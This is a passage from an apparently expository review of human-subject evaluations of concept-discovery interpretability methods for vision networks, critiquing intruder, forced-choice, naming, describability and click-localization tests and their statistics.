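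The last row of the table comes from a different task. Participants saw one crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which of the two suited it better. They chose the sub-concept about three times out of four, against a chance rate of one in two, and the result was significant for both groups of participants (*p* < 0.001). Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that splitting produces more coherent clusters. The result shows that people notice the sub-concepts are narrower, but a narrower group will usually suit one of its own members better, whatever the basis for the split. If CRAFT had split tyres by whether they were photographed from the left or the right, a left-hand tyre would probably have suited the left-hand group better too.

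### Why the scores for ACE and CRAFT are not comparable

It is tempting to read 99% for ACE and 61% for CRAFT as a ranking of the methods. The chance levels differ, but this is easy to correct for. If participants either see the intruder or guess, the share of questions in which they see it is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

This gives 99% for ACE, 63% for CRAFT's experts and 51% for its laypeople, so the gap becomes slightly wider.

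The formula can't correct for the choice of intruder. CRAFT's intruders came from the same class, while ACE's may have come from any class. ACE's participants also saw segments with clean outlines, whereas CRAFT's saw square crops that might contain several things. The two studies also used different concepts and participants. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

Grobrügge and colleagues later provided better evidence about ACE by testing it alongside their own method, HU-MCD, and its predecessor, Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD). MCD works on the positions of a network's feature map, as ICE does, and displays its concepts as blocky heatmaps. Participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and five groups of examples, all from the same class, and chose which group the region belonged to. For a police van with its tyre highlighted, the groups might show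 tyres, badges, windows, headlamps and road.

The 41 participants, recruited online, each answered five questions per method. They matched 70.2% of the regions correctly with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. HU-MCD's lead over both was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), while ACE's lead over MCD was less certain (*p* = 0.029). The task is harder than finding an intruder because participants must compare one region with five groups. Even so, ACE's fall from 99% to 43% suggests that its near-perfect score depended heavily on the alternatives participants saw.

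The paper sets chance at 20%, which is right if each participant picks one of the five groups. But participants could select up to three groups, or none, and the paper doesn't explain how multiple selections were scored. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right group, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%. HU-MCD's score is still higher than 60%.

Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20%. This raises the averages because it removes only the unlucky guessers. With 15 questions and one choice per question, about 40% of pure guessers would score below 20%, and the rest would average 27%. MCD's 31% is not much better than that. A fairer rule would exclude people only for failing attention checks, which the study also used.

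Participants also marked the groups they found recognisable, which may be the most useful part of the study. They marked 67.1% for HU-MCD, 50.3% for MCD and 45.7% for ACE, so MCD did better than ACE here even though it had done worse on matching. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class were often very similar, so people could recognise each one and still not tell them apart. When they counted only the recognisable concepts to which a participant had given a unique description within the question, the figures fell to 61.0% for HU-MCD, 38.4% for MCD and 37.8% for ACE, leaving MCD almost level with ACE.

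The short descriptions are consistent with this result. Different people's descriptions of the same HU-MCD concept had an average similarity in word meaning of 0.49, compared with 0.28 for descriptions of different concepts in the same class. For MCD, the averages were 0.41 and 0.38, so descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as descriptions of the same concept.

A failure in an intruder test could mean either that a concept's examples are incoherent or that concepts overlap. Asking people separately whether they recognise each group helps to show which problem a method has.

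### Choosing between two new images

A parallel line of research began with individual neurons, meaning single activations in a layer. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a forced-choice test for them. A participant sees two sets of reference images, one that activates the neuron strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant then sees two new images and picks the one they think also activates the neuron strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

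Participants in this test have to infer something from the reference images and apply it to new ones, which requires more than spotting an odd image. The test works for any unit with an activation, so researchers can use it on a cluster, a direction or a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same design to compare nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 80 units per model. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The researchers concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to understand.

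Many researchers believe that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which they call superposition. One neuron may then respond to tyres, cellos and the edges of lakes. People will find such a neuron confusing even if the network represents each concept clearly as a direction across many neurons. *Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability* (2024), which shares several authors with the 2026 comparison of six vision models, used a similar test to compare neurons with directions found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Colin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that testing only neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others. A low score on neurons is therefore weak evidence that people would not understand concepts discovered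 in the same network.

### Scoring above chance by elimination

The forced-choice test has a flaw for both neurons and directions. Participants can choose the right image without knowing what the unit responds to, by using the weakly activating images to work out what it does not respond to. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the weakly activating reference images show corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, the participant can reject it and choose the other.

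To find out how much this matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two of Zimmermann's models. They ranked 50,000 images by how strongly each one activated the unit, then replaced the strongest reference images with images from around rank 25,000, which provide little or no information about the unit. They left the weak references unchanged. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, scores should have fallen to 50%.

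| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Correct in Zimmermann's study | 83% | 80% |

Both scores were significantly above chance, but a little elimination would be enough to produce them. If participants could rule out an image in one trial out of five and guessed in the other four, they would be right in 20% + 40% = 60% of trials, which is the ResNet-50 result. For ViT-B/32, one trial in 14 would be enough. ResNet-50's score may be higher because the weak references of its units share an obvious subject more often, though the experiment didn't test this.

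Colin and colleagues then compared each model's original score with its own baseline. ResNet-50 scores 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the ranking reverses. They conclude that raw scores from this test can't be compared across models.

That conclusion is sound, but the reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, which favours ViT-B/32 because its lower baseline leaves more room for improvement. If we instead assume that participants either understand a unit or fall back on elimination and guessing, the formula used above for intruder tests applies, with the measured baseline in place of chance. It gives 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The baselines also have margins of error of about two points each. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original ranking, but much weaker evidence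 for reversing it.

Researchers running a forced-choice test can measure the baseline for each model or method by including the version with uninformative references. Choosing both new images so that neither resembles the weak references would also help, although this takes more work. In their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with tasks that had participants click on a concept's location or describe the concept.

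Intruder tests could use a similar control. Researchers would keep the intruder and replace the concept's own examples with random patches from the same class. With no shared concept to find, participants should do no better than chance. If they did better, something about the intruder must have made it conspicuous. Neither the ACE paper nor the CRAFT paper reports such a control, so some of their participants' correct answers may reflect differences in colour or sharpness.

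### Ratings of interpretability

Showing people a concept's examples and asking how interpretable they are takes less work. *FaCT* (2025) had people rate them from 1 to 5. FaCT is a classifier with a built-in sparse autoencoder, designed so that each concept's activation can be divided exactly among the picture's pixels. The researchers randomly drew 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one, and compared them with 60 channels, the neuron-like units of the same kind of network without the autoencoder. Random sampling is a strength because the results don't depend on anyone picking clear or important concepts.

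The researchers showed each concept as the ten images that activated it most strongly, in one version with heatmaps and in another without. They divided the 460 displays among ten questionnaires so that nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Thirty-eight volunteers completed one questionnaire each. The volunteers rated the concepts well above the channels at both layers.

The effect of the heatmaps is less certain. The paper reports that they raised ratings by about half a point at early layers, but its chart covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Selecting concepts with low scores produces an apparent improvement even if heatmaps do nothing. With 38 people and ten questionnaires, fewer than four people on average rated each display. A concept that would average 3 over many raters might get 2.5 from four strict ones, and the next four would probably rate it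 closer to 3 even without heatmaps. Comparing ratings with and without heatmaps across all 200 concepts would avoid this problem.

The largest increases in the paper are open to the same doubt, because the researchers picked them out after seeing the results. One concept, which they interpreted as upward-facing curves, gained 2.5 points. A heatmap quite plausibly helps here, since a small curve is hard to notice in ten photographs of different things. But a few striking cases can't establish how large the average effect is.

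Ratings also can't be checked against a right answer. A participant who sees ten pictures of police vans may give the concept a 5 because she thinks it is "police van", even though the network is responding to the road. An intruder test would expose this mistake if the intruder were a van without a road. In the main study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the concepts of DINOv2, the model whose concepts they located least accurately.

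### What a concept needs to pass

A trained network's score needs to be compared with scores for groups that don't depend on its training. Even an untrained network can yield crops in matching colours, which people could probably tell from an intruder. Researchers could mix in concepts from an untrained copy of the network, or clusters based on colour alone, and report how often people find the intruder in each. If the trained network's concepts do no better, the score is not evidence about what the network learned.

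Passing the test also doesn't show which reading of a concept is correct. Viewers who read the police-van patches as "tyre" or as "dark curve" will all reject a police badge, but researchers can distinguish the two readings by choosing an intruder based on its activation. For example, a patch might clearly show a tyre but hardly activate the concept, perhaps because the tyre is pale with dust. If researchers place it among five patches that activate the concept strongly, a participant looking for tyres will see nothing wrong, while one looking for dark curves will pick it out. Such patches are harder to find than badges, but they make the test depend on what the network responds to.

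Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence that people share an understanding of the concept, because they can pick the same intruder for different reasons. One person may reject the dusty tyre because it is pale and another because the photograph looks old, and both answers would count as correct.

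## Testing whether people can put a concept into words

Participants who pick the same intruder may still have different ideas of the concept. The simplest way to find out is a naming test, in which researchers show examples of the concept, ask each participant to name it in a word or short phrase, decide which answers mean the same thing, and measure how often people agree.

The agreement score depends on which answers a person or program treats as meaning the same thing, which can be hard to decide. "Tyre" and "wheel" probably count as one answer for the police-van patches, although a wheel includes the hub. "Tyre" and "rubber" are harder to judge.

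### One word per concept in ACE

The 30 people who preferred ACE's concepts to random segments 95.6% of the time also described each choice in one word. Ghorbani and colleagues counted 15 questions, which followed four practice questions. On average, 56% of participants (55% in one of the paper's captions) used the most frequent word or one of its synonyms. The two most frequent words made up 77% of the descriptions.

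If 56% of people use the most common word for a concept and 21% use the second most common, two people picked at random would still choose different words about three times out of five. The chance that they choose the same word is 0.56² + 0.21² ≈ 0.36, plus at most 0.04 for the rarer words.

The paper also gives no naming score for labelled concepts or random segments, so it's hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to ACE. Because participants saw the source pictures beside the segments, many might have written "car" even under random segments from pictures of cars.

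For one of the concepts, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If we count the words in each pair as the same answer, 63% of participants agree. If we count all four words as the same answer, because a face is part of a person, 90% agree. If we count every word as a different answer, agreement could be as low as 33%, since the 19 might have split into 10 and 9.

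The choice also affects what an analyst would believe about the model. A basketball player seen from behind is an instance of "person" but not of "face", and hiding a player's face should make little difference if the concept is "person". Merging all four words would raise the agreement score by hiding the disagreement that matters most. Researchers can avoid this by publishing all the answers for each concept along with the average.

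Another option is to compare how people group the images and ignore the words they use. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had five annotators name the regions that activated a network's units in pictures of 12 bird species, and measured how far their groupings overlapped. If one annotator writes "beak" and another writes "bill" on the same regions, their groups match, and nobody has to decide whether the words are synonyms. The annotators recognised something in a significant fraction of the images, with some individual differences. The paper reasonably suggests that explanations might have to be tailored to each person if people disagreed too much, but five annotators are too few to settle the question.

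### Scoring descriptions by word similarity

Zhang and colleagues replaced the decision about synonyms with a calculation. They used GloVe, a published table that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The similarity of two descriptions with number lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

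which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The agreement on a concept is the average over all pairs of participants.

In the study of ICE, 157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a picture with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class. They chose the concept that matched the region, then described each of the five in one or two words. Each participant practised on five pictures, then did this for 15 more. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of factorising the activations and three settings: ResNet50 on ImageNet, Inception-V3 on ImageNet, and ResNet50 on photographs of birds. They excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the regions.

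| Setting | Factorisation | Regions matched | Description similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF (ICE) | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | k-means | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF (ICE) | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | k-means | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | NMF (ICE) | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
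| | k-means | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

People matched regions to NMF's concepts far better than to PCA's in all three settings (*p* < 0.001). NMF's lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3 (*p* = 0.019). The descriptions distinguished the methods much less well, with significant differences in similarity only for the birds, where NMF and k-means tied and both beat PCA. With about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

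Word similarity is also an imprecise measure of agreement. All five concepts come from one class, so the descriptions for a dog might be "ear", "nose" and "fur". These words occur in similar texts and so have fairly similar lists. Two people who disagree about which part of the dog they are looking at can therefore still score well above zero. GloVe also tends to give opposites such as "black" and "white" similar lists. Zhang and colleagues don't report how descriptions of different concepts would score, so we can conclude little from a value of 0.52.

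On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF's, but they were correct about half as often. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants' confidence instead of checking their answers.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds of similarity. They compared their method, ConEx, with ACE and MCD on ResNet50, using nearly the same matching and naming tasks as Grobrügge and colleagues used for HU-MCD. The 58 participants each saw 15 examples from five ImageNet classes.

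| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts in a class | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Difference between the two similarities | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The last row, a simple subtraction, is the most useful for judging names. Descriptions of the same ACE or MCD concept were only slightly more alike than descriptions of different concepts. Descriptions of ConEx's concepts were more consistent and more distinct.

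ConEx had an advantage in this comparison, however, because its concepts start out as words. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation program marks the regions that match each phrase, and ConEx drops phrases that match too rarely or cover too little of the object. It then computes a vector for each remaining phrase from the classifier's activations for the matching regions. The examples of a ConEx concept are therefore chosen to share something that can be named. A participant who writes "ears" has largely recovered the phrase that produced the examples, which is better evidence about the segmentation program than about the classifier. ConEx's concepts are closer to concepts labelled by a language model than to discovered ones.

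The researchers were also testing their own method against competitors they chose. They compared ConEx with ICE on automatic measures but not with people, and they didn't test HU-MCD, for which participants had matched 70.2% of regions in the earlier study. We also can't conclude that ConEx and HU-MCD are equally clear, because ACE scored 42.9% in that study and 58.5% in this one, so a difference in classes or participants can apparently shift a score by 15 points.

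### Naming a change to a picture

A viewer shown a row of tyre patches has to work out what the patches share. Researchers can make this easier by changing one thing in a picture and asking what changed. *Explaining in Style* (2021) did this with a method called StylEx. StylEx trains a generator, a network that produces pictures from a list of numbers, to rebuild the pictures given to a classifier. The training penalises the generator when the classifier's output differs between the rebuilt picture and the original. This pushes the generator to keep even small details that affect the classifier's output.

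StylEx then changes the generator's internal numbers one at a time, in many pictures, and records the effect on the classifier. It keeps the number with the largest average effect on the chosen class, sets aside the pictures where that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. Each number it keeps is a discovered direction. Participants see each direction as an animation in which, for example, glasses appear on a face and disappear.

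In the first part of the user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two more animations showed the same attribute. They were right in 98.3% of cases for a classifier of perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93.3% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% for healthy and sick leaves. Guessing would give 50%. With an older method of choosing directions, in a generator trained without the classifier, the scores ranged from 65% for cats and dogs to 91% for leaves.

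A different set of people then watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. For all but one of StylEx's attributes, all the descriptions had at least one word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the older method's attributes.

These results are impressive, but the design made agreement more likely. The researchers used only faces and cats and dogs for this part because people know them well and would be likely to choose similar words. They used the leaf classifier, whose attributes a layperson might struggle to name, only in the matching task. A shared word is also a loose criterion, because "bigger eyes" and "darker eyes" share "eyes" but describe different changes. However, this criterion gets harder to meet as more people take part, and the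 number of participants isn't given in the main text.

Because participants described only the most prominent change, their answers can also miss what affects the classifier. If an edit adds glasses and slightly deepens the wrinkles, participants will probably write "glasses", though the wrinkles may account for most of the change in the age score. The names may also cover only a small part of the model's behaviour. Changing the top ten attributes reversed the age classifier's decision for 93.9% of pictures, but reversed the cat-and-dog classifier's decision for only 25%.

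### Free descriptions and supplied names

Giving participants a list of words to choose from would avoid most of these scoring problems, because agreement would be easy to count and the chance level would be known. Zhang and colleagues decided against a list because it can make concepts look clearer than they are. Someone with no idea what the patches show can still pick the nearest word. If the list for a police-van concept is "tyre", "badge", "window" and "road", most people will choose "tyre", including those who would have written "dark curve" or left the box empty.

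A list can also lack the right word. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) describes a cluster of baby photographs. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet". Participants choosing from ImageNet's thousand labels might well have agreed on "bassinet", which would have been wrong.

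Free description has the opposite fault, because it can make a clear concept look confusing. Suppose participants all see the same curved edge in a set of patches, but one writes "arch", another "bend" and a third "rim". They would score low on word similarity even though they have the same idea. People also find objects easier to name than shapes or textures, so they may write "tyre" because they can't think of a better phrase.

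In a third design, researchers supply one name and ask participants whether it fits. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) used this design to test automatically assigned names for the units of a sparse autoencoder. Participants first judged whether the images that activated a unit most strongly shared a concept and, if so, whether the name described it. Asking both questions is a sensible way to separate an unclear concept from a clear one with a bad name, since a single naming score would not show this difference.

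But supplying a name can also bias the viewer. Someone who reads "tyre" above the patches will check that each one could be a tyre, find that it could, and perhaps never think of "dark curve". Researchers can measure how readily people accept a name by giving some of the concepts wrong names. *CFM* (2026) used a similar control for a related question: its participants rated 990 relationships between concepts that the method had produced, along with 110 random pairings. The same approach would work for names, especially if the wrong name came from another concept in the same class.

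### Learnability and describability

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a name is right. People who look at the same patches share a language and a habit of seeing objects, so they are likely to make the same mistake. If the network responds to dark curves and all 30 participants write "tyre", another 300 will just give the same wrong answer. In their comparison of six vision models, Colin and colleagues found descriptions that were confident but wrong.

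Laina and colleagues similarly object that free naming is subjective, even when averaged over many people. They replace it with two tests that have right answers. Learnability is how well people can tell which new images belong to a group after seeing examples from it. Describability is how well they can do this from a short description instead of examples.

In the learnability test, participants saw ten images drawn at random from a cluster and two new images, one from the cluster and one from outside it. They chose the new image that fitted the examples better, so chance was 50%. In the describability test, the two new images stayed the same and a written description replaced the ten examples. The researchers limited each person to one describability question per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn the cluster from the questions.

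The clusters contained whole photographs from ImageNet and came from two networks trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. MoCo doesn't form clusters, so the researchers applied k-means to its activations to get 3,000. They picked 70 clusters per network across a range of purity, a measure of how closely a cluster matches a single ImageNet label. In a cluster with a purity of 1, all the images have the same label.

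The image from outside the cluster could be a random one or a "hard negative", taken from the cluster whose average activations were closest.

| | Examples, random negative | Examples, hard negative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |
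| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | not tested | 95.6% |

With random negatives, scores rose quickly as purity increased. Clusters with a purity between 0.5 and 0.8 already scored at least 96%, although they don't match any single ImageNet label. People can evidently learn groups that the standard labels don't cover, such as the babies.

People usually scored about as well with descriptions as with examples. However, SeLa's least pure clusters were easier to recognise from a description than from ten examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than the photos, whose subjects distract from the blur. For the ImageNet classes, where the description was just the class name, people did slightly worse with the name than with the examples. Some of the 20 class names probably misled people, such as "admiral", which refers to a butterfly in ImageNet.

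Hard negatives lowered the scores to between 55% and 75%, but this doesn't mean that the clusters were incoherent. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, so the nearest cluster often showed almost the same thing. Sometimes people could still see a difference, such as between beach volleyball and indoor volleyball, but often the difference was slight.

Each score for the SeLa and MoCo clusters is based on 600 answers, which gives a margin of error of at most four percentage points. But this calculation treats the answers as independent, even though they cover only ten clusters. Another ten clusters of similar purity could give a noticeably different average.

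Describability comes closer than agreement to testing whether a name is right, because a description has to work for someone who has not seen the examples. It also avoids the problem of synonyms, since "tyre" and "wheel" will get similar scores if they lead people to the same images. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, but the method would work just as well for names from participants in a naming test.

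As with intruders, the choice of the outside image determines how strict the test is. The describability scores appear to come only from tests with randomly chosen outside images, which a vague or partly wrong description can easily pass.

Choosing the new images by how strongly they activate the concept would help here too. Suppose one image is a black archway, which activates the concept strongly, and another is a spare wheel in a white cover, which hardly activates it. People who had read "dark curve" would score higher than people who had read "tyre", even if nearly everyone in the naming test had written "tyre".

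## Testing whether people can locate and describe a concept in new images

Participants can also show how they interpret a concept by clicking on it in a new picture. Someone looking for tyres will click on a wheel, while someone looking for dark curves may click elsewhere. Researchers can then compare the clicks with the network's response to the picture.

In a 2026 paper, Colin and colleagues used this task to compare six vision models. One group of participants clicked on concepts in new pictures, and another described concepts in words. The paper calls these two abilities localizability and semanticity.

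### Six models and their most important concepts

All six models are vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they were trained to predict the labels people gave to pictures. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B, so it is the fairest comparison for them.

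For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the last layer's activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. They also trained a linear classifier on top of each model, without changing the model, to find out which concepts mattered for recognising ImageNet's classes. They calculated a concept's importance in a picture by multiplying its activation by how steeply the class score rises with that activation.

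To test all the models on the same pictures, the researchers drew one from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and took the three concepts most important to each model's prediction. This gave 1,677 picture-concept pairs per model. Some concepts recurred, so the pairs covered 1,305 different concepts for ViT-B (about 1.3 pairs per concept) and 545 for CLIP (about three). That is enough pairs to compare models, but too few per concept to judge any single concept.

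For each concept, participants had a synthetic image, nine example pictures and heatmaps. The instructions warned them that the concept was not necessarily about the main object.

The researchers recruited about 440 native English speakers online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks, and finished in a reasonable time. Colin, Oliver and Serre report the same clicking data in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* They count 228 people who clicked, or about 40 per model, which leaves 149 who wrote descriptions.

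### Scoring a click

The score for a click comes from a heatmap of the new picture, which the participant doesn't see. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *m* be the same share for the picture's mean value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m*, if *p* is below *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), otherwise.

Suppose the mean sits at percentile 0.70 because a few bright pixels pull it well above the median. A click at percentile 0.85 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1. The paper multiplies these scores by 100 in its main results.

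A score of 0.5 therefore means clicking on a spot with average activation. Colin and colleagues claimed in the first version of the paper that random clicks would also average 0.5, but dropped the claim in the current version. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.5*m*, or 0.40 in the example. If the mean were at percentile 0.90, the average would be 0.30. The scale therefore tends to lower the scores of concepts confined to a small region. Models with such concepts still scored highest, so this flaw is unlikely to explain their lead.

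A more serious problem, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that participants could ignore the explanation and always click on the main object. ImageNet pictures usually have one prominent object, and the concepts that matter most for recognising it will often lie on it. Participants could score well above 0.5 this way, and they would score best on the models whose concepts lie on the object most often. Colin and colleagues measured a comparable shortcut in the forced-choice test but report no such control for their own task. A control group could see only the new picture and click where they expect a concept to be. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much people learned from the explanation.

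### Scoring a description

For the description task, the researchers chose about 300 concepts per model, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest to locate. Participants wrote a short description of each concept they saw and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 4,470 descriptions, or about 30 per person.

Two programs scored the text. To measure plausibility, the researchers cut a small square around the brightest point of the heatmap in each of the nine example pictures. They then used CLIP, which converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how well the description matched the squares. They used squares because a description can score well against whole pictures just by naming the main object. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The chance level was 0.19, the average score for descriptions paired with pictures from other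 concepts.

The paper measured agreement by using a language program called MPNet to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were. MPNet can compare whole sentences, not just single words. But like the ICE paper, this one doesn't report a score for descriptions of different concepts, so there is no baseline for comparison.

Confidence helps to interpret agreement and plausibility. If a concept is ambiguous, agreement and confidence should both be low. If people have misread it without noticing, plausibility should be low but confidence high.

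### Results for the six models

The table gives the median for location, plausibility and agreement, and the average for confidence.

| | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
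| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on location, plausibility and agreement, and Colin and colleagues report these differences as highly significant (*p* < 0.001). In their study of neurons, Zimmermann and colleagues had found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. Colin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using discovered concepts and different tasks. But ViT-S, the smaller supervised model, was barely ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP on location, so the result is clearer for ViT-B than for supervised models in general.

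People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A researcher who chose the model whose concepts felt clearest would have picked DINOv2. But the average confidence ratings were all within 0.3 points of one another, so they barely distinguish the models.

Models that scored well on the location task tended to score well on the description task. Across models, location scores correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. Colin and colleagues suggest that one of the two tasks may be enough in future. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but testing whether people understand a particular concept still requires both tasks, because the study also shows individual concepts that people could locate but not describe, or the reverse.

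### What went with understanding

Colin and colleagues then looked for model properties that correlated with higher scores. They measured how well each model performed at classifying ImageNet pictures, segmentation (labelling the regions of a picture), and grouping (telling which patches belong to the same object). They also measured how compact the concepts' activations were and how closely each model matched human perception. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 0.05 level.

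| Property of the model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Compactness of activations | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Broad category similarity (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Broad category similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine visual similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
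| Attending to the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are collections of human judgments about which pictures are most alike. Broad category similarity covers questions such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while fine similarity covers smaller visual differences, such as those between two butterfly species.

Compactness, which the paper calls locality, is the strongest predictor. Its measure is the Hoyer index of a heatmap with *n* pixels,

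*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂) / (√*n* − 1),

where *L*₁ is the sum of the pixel values and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four equally bright pixels, *L*₁ = 4 and *L*₂ = 2, so *H* = 0. With one bright pixel and three black ones, *H* = 1. With two bright pixels, *H* is about 0.59, whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners.

The index ignores position, so Colin and colleagues also measured how far each heatmap could be compressed as an image file. Connected regions compress better than scattered dots. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher on all three measures, but the relationship was significant only for agreement.

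Compactness plausibly helps because a viewer who sees a headlamp highlighted in all nine examples knows what to look for.

However, the compactness index and the click scores both come from the same kind of heatmap. If the heatmap technique works badly on a model, the heatmaps may be both blurred and wrong, and the model would then get low compactness and click scores even if its concepts were clear. The paper doesn't raise this objection. The objection applies less to the correlation with agreement, because agreement is scored from text alone, although the people who wrote the text had also studied the heatmaps.

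The figures in the table appear to be ordinary correlations, although the paper labels them as rank correlations. Rank correlations compare only the order of the models, while ordinary correlations also use the distances between scores. Six models without ties can't give a rank correlation of 0.91, because the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94. The accuracies that Colin and colleagues list for the same models also give −0.48 only as an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation with location would be about −0.75 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.77 for broad category similarity, and neither is significant with six models.

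The conclusion that performance is unrelated to understanding is therefore too strong. With six models, a correlation of −0.48 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.5, so there could be a strong trade-off. All six correlations for classification and segmentation are negative. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models give little statistical power and make it hard to separate properties that vary together. They also tested more than 30 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

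### Changing a model to make its concepts clearer

Changing a model gives better evidence about causes than comparing different models. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task to test people on concepts from DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had tuned to match the human judgments in NIGHTS.

| | Location | ImageNet accuracy | Match with NIGHTS |
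|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 84% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Tuned DINOv2 | 86.8 | 77% | 95.5% |

Tuning raised DINOv2's location score by almost 16 points, to about the level of ViT-B in the larger study. The tuned model's concepts also looked more compact, which fits the idea that compactness helps. But NIGHTS contains fine similarity judgments, and across the six models, agreement with such judgments did not correlate with how well people understood the concepts. Apparently, changing a property a lot in one model can affect understanding even if that property doesn't explain the smaller differences between models.

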